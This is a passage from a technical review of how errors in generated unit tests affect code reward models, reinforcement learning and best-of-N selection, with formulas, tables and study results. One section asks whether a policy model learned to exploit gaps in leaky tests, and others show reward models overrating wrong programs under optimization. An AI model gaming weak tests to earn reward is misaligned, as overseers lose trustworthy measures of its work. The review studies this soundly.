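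Requiring a program to pass two generated tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it again. Gureja and colleagues found that each added test removed a disproportionate number of hard problems from the training data, as one would expect if test writers make more mistakes on hard problems. Losing those problems probably matters, because in another experiment a training set with 40% hard problems led to a score 6 points higher than one with 20%, even though the researchers had lowered the required pass rate to 0.6.

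Accepting programs that failed a few tests often helped as well. Required pass rates of 0.6 to 0.8 gave better results than 1.0 in most of the programming languages, but the effect depended on the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark with human-written problems, reducing the required pass rate to 0.7 lowered the score by half a point with the simplest tests and raised it by a point with the richer ones. If only a few easy tests are used to keep wrong programs out of the training set, ignoring a failure makes the filter much weaker.

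In their most controlled comparison, Gureja and colleagues trained models on two sets of programs, each with one program for each of the same problems. The average pass rate was 0.85 in one set and 0.05 in the other. The model trained on the better programs scored 3 points higher, so the test results do carry information despite the low kappa. Still, the bad programs did strikingly little harm. A model that imitates programs can apparently learn a good deal from ones that fail nearly every test.

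Label errors probably harm a reward model more than a model trained to write programs. The program-writing model trains only on accepted programs, so a false reject removes one example from its training data. A reward model also trains on the rejected programs, so a false reject teaches it to give a correct program a low score. If the tests put a pair of programs in the wrong order, that pair teaches the reward model to prefer the worse program.

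### Random errors and repeated errors

Reinforcement learning on test results also uses both accepted and rejected programs, and several studies from 2026 examine how much error it can stand. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the basic calculation. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a correct program earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

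With a false accept rate of 20% and a false reject rate of 10%, J (1 minus the sum of the two rates) is 0.7, so the average signal still points toward correct programs but is 30% weaker than with error-free labels. The signal vanishes only when the two rates add up to 1.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted test results while training Qwen3-8B on MBPP. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and the researchers reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups. At reversal rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached with clean results, although the 95% interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. At 40% the score dropped substantially. The pattern of the errors also mattered. Reversing 10% of individual test results instead of 10% of groups lowered the best score from 89.1 to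 85.4, though only two training runs used individual reversals.

The researchers drew these random errors afresh each time a problem came up, but the errors of real tests repeat. If no test contains a negative number, candidate C passes every time, and so does every other program with the same bug. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly warns that labels from language models can introduce systematic biases as well as random noise.

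Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied repeated errors by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with two rewards. One came from the original MBPP tests, about three per problem. The other came from MBPP+, an extended version of the benchmark with roughly 105 automatically generated tests per problem. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the larger set of tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, so they overstated the model's performance, but training with them did little harm to its results on new problems.

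Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Of these, 47.6% were actually wrong. Many of the others had failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem did not allow, or hit a time limit. Any measurement of false accepts that relies on a larger set of generated tests has the same problem, because the larger set also contains errors.

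The untrained model's programs already produced the same wrong outputs, and these did not become more frequent among the rewarded programs during training, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. That could change with larger models or longer training. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false accepts, unlike random ones, made training stall or collapse.

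False rejects did more measurable damage in a study of larger software repairs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks whose tests come from GitHub rather than from a language model. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, looked for faulty tests, and a suspected fault counted only if the tests actually rejected a reasonable alternative repair. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct repairs, often because it checks for something the task description never mentions. In the sample of tasks for the training experiments, the share was 74% among tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved and 20% among those it sometimes solved. When no program passes a problem's tests, the cause may therefore be bad tests rather than a hard problem.

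False accepts were common too. At least 26.1% of the distinct repairs that passed were wrong, and the share stayed between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty. If the false accept rate had been fixed, as in the Bayes illustration, the share would have fallen steeply on the easier tasks. The likely explanation is that some tasks look easy because their tests accept almost anything.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the 9-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on sets of 512 tasks of equal difficulty. Training on tasks that had passed the audit raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points compared with training on the original tasks. Adding new tests that caught about a quarter of the false accepts made no detectable difference.

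Both of these studies found little harm from false accepts, but neither trained a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy model only has to become somewhat more likely to write correct programs. A reward model used for best-of-N selection has to distinguish correct programs from nearly correct ones, which are the ones that incomplete tests accept. Random labeling errors should partly average out over hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, but the reward model learns errors that repeat across many problems.

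### Reward models trained on better and worse labels

Few experiments vary the quality of the labels and then test the resulting reward model. Zeng and colleagues did so with AceCoder's filter, which deletes the tests that a larger model's program fails. They trained one reward model on the filtered tests and another on the unfiltered ones, and used each to pick the best of 16 programs. These are the average scores over the benchmarks:

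| Policy model | Greedy baseline | Reward model, unfiltered tests | Reward model, filtered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 45.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 56.6 | 57.6 |

The filter added 2.5 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the quality of the tests matters, and the averages support them. But for Llama, the reward model trained on unfiltered tests already beat the greedy baseline by 4.3 points, out of a total improvement of 6.8. The requirements for a preference pair probably helped, since a few wrong tests can't easily produce a gap of more than 0.4 in pass rate.

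For Qwen2.5-Coder, the filter raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, from 36.9 to 40.1. It lowered the score on HumanEval from 91.5 to 90.2, and on HumanEval+, which has the same problems with more tests, from 86.0 to 82.9. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these drops are about two and five problems, and another training run might not reproduce them. The filter also discards whole questions, so the reward models trained with and without it may differ in their training questions as well as in the accuracy of their labels.

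Zhu and colleagues compared two sources of labels for CodeScaler. One version of the reward model learned from DeepCoder's verified tests and the other from KodCode's generated ones. In both cases the candidates came from reinforcement learning on the model Qwen3-8B-Base. Zhu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on a third collection, rStarCoder, and measured how often its programs were correct:

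| Labels for the reward model | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| KodCode (generated tests) | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| DeepCoder (verified tests) | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

Training on the verified labels gave better results on all three benchmarks, with the largest gap on CodeForces. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the supervision. That is plausible, but the two collections also differ in their problems. DeepCoder's problems, like those in the three benchmarks, come mostly from programming contests. A reward model trained on contest problems might well judge contest programs better, even with equally good labels. The table also omits MBPP, which Zhu and colleagues use in their other comparisons.

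A cleaner experiment would label the same candidates twice, once with generated tests and once with verified ones. AceCoder's ablation comes closer to this but has no verified tests. Both experiments suggest that better labels make a better reward model, but neither gives a good estimate of how much worse the model is when its labels come from generated tests alone.

### Strict or graded labels

AceCoder's rule (Zeng et al.) can count a program as good even if it fails a few tests, but CodeScaler's strict rule (Zhu et al.) does not. Zhu and colleagues argue that a program that passes most of the tests may still have a logical error, so counting it as good adds noise to the labels.

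They compared the strict version of CodeScaler with the version that has a 0.7 threshold, both in best-of-8 selection and as the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Benchmark | Best-of-8, strict | Best-of-8, 0.7 threshold | Reinforcement learning, strict | Reinforcement learning, 0.7 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 41.29 | 40.84 | 24.80 | 24.20 |
| CodeContests | 36.82 | 35.88 | 33.94 | 35.04 |
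| MBPP | 80.09 | 79.64 | 75.90 | 71.09 |
| CodeForces | 13.33 | 13.28 | 19.61 | 21.44 |
| Average | 42.88 | 42.41 | 38.56 | 37.94 |

The strict version has the higher average in both settings, and Zhu and colleagues take this as support for strict labels, but the gaps are too small to show which version is better. In best-of-8 selection, strict labels lead on every benchmark by less than a point, and a point on CodeContests is about two of its 239 problems. In reinforcement learning, the threshold version is ahead on CodeContests and CodeForces, the two hardest benchmarks for the untrained model apart from LiveCodeBench. Strict labels have the higher average in this setting only because they lead by nearly 5 points on MBPP. Without MBPP, the threshold version would lead by 26.9 to 26.1.

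The experiment also did not try AceCoder's full rule, which has two further conditions besides the threshold.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against graded scores from reinforcement learning without a reward model. It compares the strict binary label with the pass rate as the reward. The pass rate is attractive because it can help the model learn from hard problems. If none of the 16 programs that the policy model writes for a problem passes every test, the strict reward is 0 for all of them and the model learns nothing from that problem, whereas with the pass rate, programs that pass more tests still get higher rewards.

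Li and colleagues found that training with the pass rate as the reward, instead of the strict reward, did not produce better models. They compared the two rewards on three models, one of which they trained with two algorithms. Switching to the pass rate changed the average share of test problems solved in one attempt by +0.3, −0.2, −2.2 and −0.1 points. With 16 attempts per problem, the strict reward was ahead in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. In the first comparison, the pass rate sped up learning early on, but the advantage faded.

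Li and colleagues looked at 392 problems for which none of the sampled programs was fully correct. They used DeepSeek-R1 to compare each program with a correct one and classify it as fixable with a small repair or wrong in its whole approach. Of these problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best program with a wrong approach had a higher pass rate than the best repairable one.

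One of their examples asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. One program multiplies everything together and divides by the current cell, which produces enormous numbers. It passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program takes a more useful approach but has a logical error and passes none. Scoring by pass rate favors the first program, though the second is closer to a correct solution.

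This also affects AceCoder's labels, because a pass rate of 84% is high enough for the too-slow program to be the preferred one in a pair. AceCoder would leave out the program that passes no tests, but if that program had passed a tenth of them, AceCoder would rank it below the slow one. Strict labels mark both programs wrong, so the two would not form a pair. Still, the repairable program's pass rate was at least as high as the other's in almost two-thirds of the 318 problems, and a reward model that selects among finished programs does not have to identify the one that is easiest to repair. The argument is stronger against using pass rates as a training reward than against using pass-rate thresholds to form preference pairs.

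Differences in the tests could explain why these results disagree. Accepting programs that fail a test is most useful where wrong expected outputs are common. DeepCoder's verified tests should have few wrong outputs, and Li and colleagues also used problems with established tests. In Gureja and colleagues' experiments, lowering the pass threshold did harm with the simplest tests, which were few and easy. It helped with their richer tests, which numbered about eight per problem, so a program could fail two and still pass enough to give good evidence that it was correct.

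AceCoder has many tests per question, so it is closer to the richer kind of test suite. That favours a threshold, though nobody in this dispute has trained reward models on strict and graded labels from the same generated tests. The best rule may also vary with the question. If several candidates that behave identically all fail the same single test, the test is more likely to be wrong than the programs, and a developer could delete it and apply the strict rule to the remaining tests.

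## What a best-of-N score measures

The best-of-N score is the share of benchmark problems on which the reward model's top-scoring candidate passes the benchmark tests. As a formula:

score(N) = average over problems of E[c(best)]

Here c is 1 if a candidate passes every test and 0 otherwise, and "best" is the candidate with the highest reward among the N. E is the expected value, which is needed because a different set of N samples could lead to a different pick.

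The reward model affects a best-of-N score only through how it ranks the candidates. The top candidate's reward would be a poor measure of its quality, since it can rank first partly because the model happened to overrate it. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the selection scores to evaluate the winner can overstate how good it is. The benchmark tests therefore provide the separate check that the winner needs.

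### Getting every N from one set of candidates

Researchers usually want the score for several values of N, and sampling new candidates for each value would be wasteful. A better estimator uses one set of M scored candidates per problem and averages the best-of-N result over every possible subset of size N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this estimator and credits it to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021).

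Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the M candidates from the highest reward to the lowest. The candidate at rank j wins a subset if the subset contains it and the other N − 1 members all rank below it. There are M − j candidates below it, so

score(N) for one problem = Σⱼ [C(M − j, N − 1) / C(M, N)] · cⱼ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m, and cⱼ is 1 if the candidate at rank j is correct.

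Suppose a reward model ranks four candidates, and from best to worst they are wrong, right, right, wrong. For N = 2 there are six possible pairs. The reward model picks the top candidate in three of them, the second in two and the third in one. The score is (3 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 1/2, which is no better than picking at random. An oracle, which always picks a correct candidate if there is one, fails only on the pair of two wrong candidates, so it scores 5/6.

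The same four candidates give the whole curve:

| N | Best-of-N score | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

As N grows, the overrated wrong candidate is in more of the subsets, and it wins every subset it is in.

Candidates with the same score each get the average result of their tied group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) does this for image models. Ties are rare when a reward model scores the candidates but common when the score is the number of tests passed. For the oracle score, the formula simplifies to 1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N), where k is the number of correct candidates. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses this version to measure coverage.

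The estimate is noisier when N is close to M. At N = M there is only one subset, so each problem contributes a single pick. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, a score of 80% then has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing two reward models on the same candidates is less noisy than that, because both are likely to succeed on the easy problems and fail on the hardest ones.

### Average, greedy and oracle

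A common way to summarise a best-of-N score is the share of the gap between the greedy baseline and the oracle score that selection recovers:

share recovered = (best-of-N − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

A reward model that does no better than the greedy baseline gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Measuring from the average instead of the greedy baseline can reverse the verdict. Zeng and colleagues report these HumanEval scores for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with 64 candidates per problem:

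| | Score |
|---|---|
| Average candidate | 86.0 |
| Pick of the 7B AceCoder reward model | 90.9 |
| Greedy baseline | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 98.2 |

Compared with the average candidate, the reward model recovers 40% of the possible improvement. Compared with the greedy baseline, it recovers −9%, so a developer would have done slightly better by asking for one program and skipping the other 63. (The difference from greedy is a single problem out of 164, so "no better" is a fairer description than "worse".)

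Both baselines are valid. Comparing the best-of-N score with the average shows whether the reward model can tell right programs from wrong ones at all, and here it clearly can. Comparing it with the greedy baseline shows whether sampling and scoring many programs is worth the extra computation. When two reward models rank the same candidates, the choice of baseline doesn't affect which scores higher.

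The average also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Zeng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, tried four temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8 on a range of models. The lowest usually gave the best results with one attempt, and the highest with 100 attempts. A high temperature therefore lowers the average, which makes it easier for a reward model to improve on it. The greedy baseline avoids this problem, though greedy programs aren't always better than sampled ones. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on HumanEval, Zeng and colleagues measured 36.6 for greedy and 37.1 for the average candidate.

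The oracle score rises with N, so the share of it that selection recovers can shrink even as the best-of-N score improves. Brown and colleagues saw this on MATH, a set of math problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the oracle score from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement from any of their selection methods, which included a reward model, was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### A selector that accepts or rejects

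Some selectors only accept or reject each candidate, such as a set of tests used under the strict rule or a reward model with a fixed threshold. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the success rate of such a selector when it submits one accepted candidate at random. If the selector accepts no candidates, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

For a given problem, let p be the policy model's success rate, t the share of correct programs that the selector accepts, and f its false accept rate. A sampled candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The selector accepts a sampled candidate, correct or not, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

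Two things must happen for the selector to succeed. It must accept at least one of the N candidates, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and the one it submits must be correct. To find the second probability, imagine checking the candidates in random order and submitting the first accepted one, which is equivalent to choosing at random among those accepted. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many rejections came before it. So

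success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision of the selector. More samples cannot push it any higher.

Take p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Then a = 0.27, s = 0.34 and the ceiling is 0.79.

| N | Success with the selector | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
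| 16 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The selector's score is close to its maximum with eight candidates. Using it on a single candidate is worse than using no selector, because it sometimes rejects a correct program and leaves nothing else to submit. Iyengar found the same effect in real software repairs, where using a language model's judgment to filter single attempts lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

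The ceiling a/s is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Like the accuracy of positive labels, it is much lower for hard problems. With the same t and f, the ceiling is 0.32 for a problem that the policy model solves 5% of the time and 0.97 for one that it solves 80% of the time.

For this reason the formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a benchmark's average rates can give very wrong results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give an oracle score of 96%. The actual score is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Iyengar also assumes that the candidates for a problem are independent, and warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers may make the predictions less accurate.

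### The earlier result on imperfect tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already described this ceiling for tests. There, a model keeps writing programs until one passes HumanEval's original tests, and a much larger set of tests then checks whether that program is correct. More attempts help the model find a program that passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

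One study found that programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited sampling, several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, because that attempt was correct more often than their passing programs were.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the case where submitting a wrong program does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. Submitting a program is then worthwhile on average only if it has a more than 80% chance of being correct. Passing programs for easy problems meet this condition and take few attempts to find. Further attempts mostly produce passing programs for hard problems, where a passing program is less likely to be correct.

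Iyengar builds on this work and reports replicating its link between a model's ability and false accepts, but uses a different measure. Stroebl and colleagues mainly compare the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Across 17 models on HumanEval, this share rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

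Both can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. Suppose every correct program passes, and Vicuna-7B is correct 10% of the time and GPT-4o 87% of the time, close to their scores on the larger set of tests. With Iyengar's false accept rates, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 4% of GPT-4o's.

Iyengar's refinement applies to selectors that give scores. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers to mathematics problems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cleared a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this held for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give. The reward models had scored all of the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong. This shift wouldn't affect best-of-N selection,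 which doesn't use a threshold, and a set of tests under the strict rule has no threshold to adjust.

### Picking the top score

A reward model in best-of-N selection submits the candidate with the highest score, so the average precision over all reasonably good scores matters less and less as N grows. Iyengar proves that success then tends to the precision among the very highest-scoring candidates. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the whole curve as an integral:

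score(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Here u is a candidate's position in the reward model's ranking of everything the policy model might write for the problem, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Q(u) is the probability that a candidate at that position is correct. The factor N·u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's position. This density is uniform at N = 1. At N = 64, the winner has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of coming from the top 1% of the ranking.

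If Q never decreases toward the top, the score never falls as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove that the score can turn downward only if Q does.

A few confidently wrong programs are enough to cause this. Suppose that for some problem the top 2% of the ranking is all wrong, the next 28% is all correct, and the bottom 70% is all wrong. Selection succeeds if none of the N candidates comes from the top 2% and at least one comes from the correct group, which has probability 0.98^N − 0.70^N:

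| N | Best-of-N score | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

This reward model ranks the correct program higher in 97% of all pairs of one correct and one wrong program. It is excellent at selecting from 8 candidates but slightly worse than random choice with 64.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that many reward models got worse on MBPP+ as the number of candidates grew. Gui and colleagues reanalysed the same public data, which cover 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five benchmarks. In six combinations, the candidates that the reward model ranked in the top eighth were less accurate than the average candidate. All six were on MBPP+, the only coding benchmark. A single score at N = 8 might not show such a decline, so reports on reward models should include the curve of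 score against N.

On the software repairs, Iyengar found that submitting the highest-scoring attempt worked better than using any fixed score threshold when there were at least two attempts. Results for larger N were hard to predict because they depend on the few highest scores. Iyengar's method overestimated success by 5 points when it used the observed spread of scores and underestimated it by 7 when it assumed a bell curve.

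### How much pressure best-of-N applies

Best-of-N selection can make a particular program at most N times as likely to be the output, because the program can be selected only if the policy model writes it at least once in N attempts. Suppose the policy model writes a certain kind of wrong program once in 100,000 attempts, and the reward model gives it the highest possible score. With 64 candidates per problem, that kind of program would be selected for at most 64 in 100,000 problems on average, so this flaw in the reward model would barely affect a best-of-64 score.

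The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy model. For each selected program, take the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made it, then average over the selected programs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The winner's position in the ranking has density N·u^(N−1), compared with 1 for a random candidate, and the average logarithm of that ratio is

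log N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Many papers gave log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original policy model, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is close to exact when the policy model rarely writes the same thing twice, but the true divergence can be much smaller when the model has few different outputs. With two equally likely possible outputs, for example, even perfect selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. On easy programming problems, where a policy model may write the same short solution repeatedly, the formula's value of 3.2 nats for N = 64 is therefore probably an overestimate.

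Reinforcement learning can move much further from the policy model than best-of-N selection can. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, training typically reached about 10 nats from the policy model before the true quality started to fall. Best-of-N selection would need about 60,000 candidates per problem to reach the same distance. The comparison is rough, because summarisation isn't programming and two methods can produce different outputs at the same distance from the policy model. But reinforcement learning has no limit like the factor of N, so it can turn the one-in-100,000 program into the policy model's usual answer.

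The same limit applies to defects at the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues show that the top fraction δ of the ranking can change a best-of-N score by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. If a reward model's judgments are worthless only in the top thousandth, a best-of-64 score can drop by at most about 6 points. A curve that is still rising at N = 64 is therefore good evidence about selection with up to 64 candidates, but weak evidence about stronger optimization.

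### Errors in the benchmark tests

Every number in a best-of-N evaluation depends on the benchmark tests, which have the same two faults as the tests behind the training labels. HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues describe a ChatGPT program that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorts them and then converts the result to a set, which doesn't keep the order, but it passes every HumanEval test because its outputs on the few short examples happen to come out in order.

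To catch such errors, Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+, which has an average of 764 tests per problem. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs per problem, and a program made hundreds more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference solution computed the expected outputs. The researchers first had to rewrite HumanEval's reference solutions because 18 of them were defective, including one that rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date.

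MBPP+ is the corresponding extension of MBPP. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as having 378 tasks, with clearer wording where the original descriptions were ambiguous.

The larger sets of tests lower scores and can change how models rank. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+. The open model Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on HumanEval (71.3% to 73.2%) but above it on HumanEval+ (67.1% to 63.4%). The ranking of reward models can change too. In Zeng and colleagues' best-of-64 results for Qwen2.5-Coder, the 7B reward model leads the 32B one by two problems on HumanEval and trails it by one on HumanEval+, though differences this small could easily be chance.

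Weak tests can inflate the oracle score far more than the average candidate's score. If the policy model never solves a problem but 2% of its wrong programs pass, the average candidate scores 2%, while the oracle score with 64 candidates is 73%. Most problems don't seem to be like this in practice. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching from HumanEval to HumanEval+ lowered the greedy baseline by 6.7 points and the oracle score by only 3.7, probably because most problems had a correct program among the 64 candidates.

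Newer benchmarks have better tests, but not perfect ones. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, found that every model it evaluated scored lower as the number of tests grew. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a sample of 101 programs in which LiveCodeBench had a false positive rate of 6.5%. An error of that size could matter for a reward model whose score differs from the baseline by 2 or 3 points.

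Benchmark tests also reject correct programs. When Brown and colleagues ran the correct Python solutions included in CodeContests on the benchmark's tests, at least one solution failed for 35 of 122 problems. Some problems allow several correct outputs while the tests accept only one, and some tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out. A reward model that picks a correct program for such a problem may get no credit.

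Random errors of this kind lower or raise all selectors' scores to a similar extent. Errors that the benchmark shares with the training labels are harder to notice. Suppose neither the generated tests used for training nor the benchmark tests include negative numbers. The reward model then learns to give high scores to programs like candidate C, which starts its two largest values at zero, and the benchmark counts them as successes. Stroebl and colleagues similarly note that if they had used HumanEval's original tests both to select and to evaluate programs, they could not have detected the wrong programs that passed.

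## Best-of-N results for trained code reward models

Zeng and colleagues tested the AceCoder reward models on programs from three policy models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. These are small open models from 2024, far weaker than current ones, so the relevant result is how much selection improves each model's performance. Each model wrote 64 programs per problem at a temperature of 1.0. The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require calling functions from many software libraries.

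The table gives the results for the 7B reward model. Each number is an average of nine scores, including two each from HumanEval and MBPP (with the original and the extended tests) and four from BigCodeBench. The last column is the share of the gap between the greedy baseline and the oracle score that was recovered by selecting from 64 candidates.

| Policy model | Greedy baseline | Best of 16 | Best of 32 | Best of 64 | Oracle score (N = 64) | Share recovered |
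|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.8 | 36.6 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 60.3 | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 47.7 | 48.9 | 49.3 | 72.3 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.2 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 78.9 | 11% |

The reward model beat the greedy baseline for all three policy models, and most of the improvement came from the first 16 candidates. Increasing N from 16 to 64 added 2.0 points for Mistral, 1.6 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The 32B reward model did better, scoring 41.7 with Mistral, 49.8 with Llama and 59.2 with Qwen2.5-Coder at N = 64, which closed 48%, 28% and 17% of the gap, respectively.

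### Why stronger policy models gained less

Zeng and colleagues note that the improvement is larger where the gap between the greedy baseline and the oracle score is larger, since there is more to gain. The gap explains only part of the difference in improvement between models. It is a third smaller for Qwen2.5-Coder than for Mistral (23.7 points versus 35.5), but the improvement is four-fifths smaller (2.6 points versus 13.8).

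The choice of baseline accounts for some of the rest. Qwen2.5-Coder's average candidate scored 51.0, so sampling at a temperature of 1.0 lowered its score by 4.2 points compared with greedy decoding. The reward model improved on the average candidate by 6.8 points, but most of that gain offset the loss from sampling. Measured from the average candidate instead of the greedy baseline, the shares recovered are 43%, 36% and 24%, which is a less steep decline.

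A strong policy model already solves the easier problems with its greedy program, so selection can add only problems that the greedy program fails. Correct programs are probably also rarer on these problems, and on many of them perhaps one or two of the 64 candidates are correct. Suppose a reward model ranks a random correct program above a random wrong one 90% of the time, and its scores for correct and wrong programs follow two bell curves of equal width. If 8 of 64 candidates are correct, it picks a correct one about 90% of the time. If only one is correct, it picks that one about 32% of the time.

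A further reason is that the 7B reward model was built on the strongest of the three policy models. It should detect many of Mistral's mistakes because its base model would not make them. When the base model generates the candidates, more of the wrong ones contain errors that the reward model is also likely to miss.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scores 55.2 with a single program, which is higher than the reward model built from it achieves by choosing among 64 programs from Llama (49.3) or Mistral (38.6). A developer who has the base model would do better to let it write the program than to use its reward model with these weaker policy models. The same is true of the 32B model. Zeng and colleagues point out that the 32B reward model raises Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to about 59.5, level with the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2.5. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 62.6 with a single program from greedy decoding.

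### Benchmarks on which more candidates did not help

Large differences between benchmarks are not visible in the averages. In the next table, the score rises with N, as it normally does, only in the last row.

| Benchmark, policy model and reward model | Greedy baseline | Best of 16 | Best of 32 | Best of 64 | Oracle score (N = 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 91.5 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 98.2 |
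| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 91.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| MBPP+, Llama, 7B | 54.8 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 82.3 |
| MBPP+, Llama, 32B | 54.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 82.3 |
| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 71.4 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 90.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama, 7B | 18.0 | 26.1 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 40.8 |

Qwen2.5-Coder, the strongest policy model, had little room to improve on HumanEval, and neither reward model raised its score there. This lowers the overall share of the gap recovered for Qwen2.5-Coder. On LiveCodeBench, where Qwen2.5-Coder fails most problems, the 7B reward model raised the score from 34.2 to 40.1 and recovered 25% of the gap, more than twice its overall share.

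On MBPP+, by contrast, selection helps, but less with 64 candidates than with 16. For Llama and the 7B reward model, the score drops from 64.3 to 61.9, or by about nine of the 378 problems. One such drop could be chance, but the score fell between 16 and 64 candidates in four of the six combinations of policy model and reward model, which is consistent with what Gui and colleagues found for other reward models on this benchmark. The larger reward model also did worse than the smaller one on Llama's programs, so using a larger network does not fix the problem.

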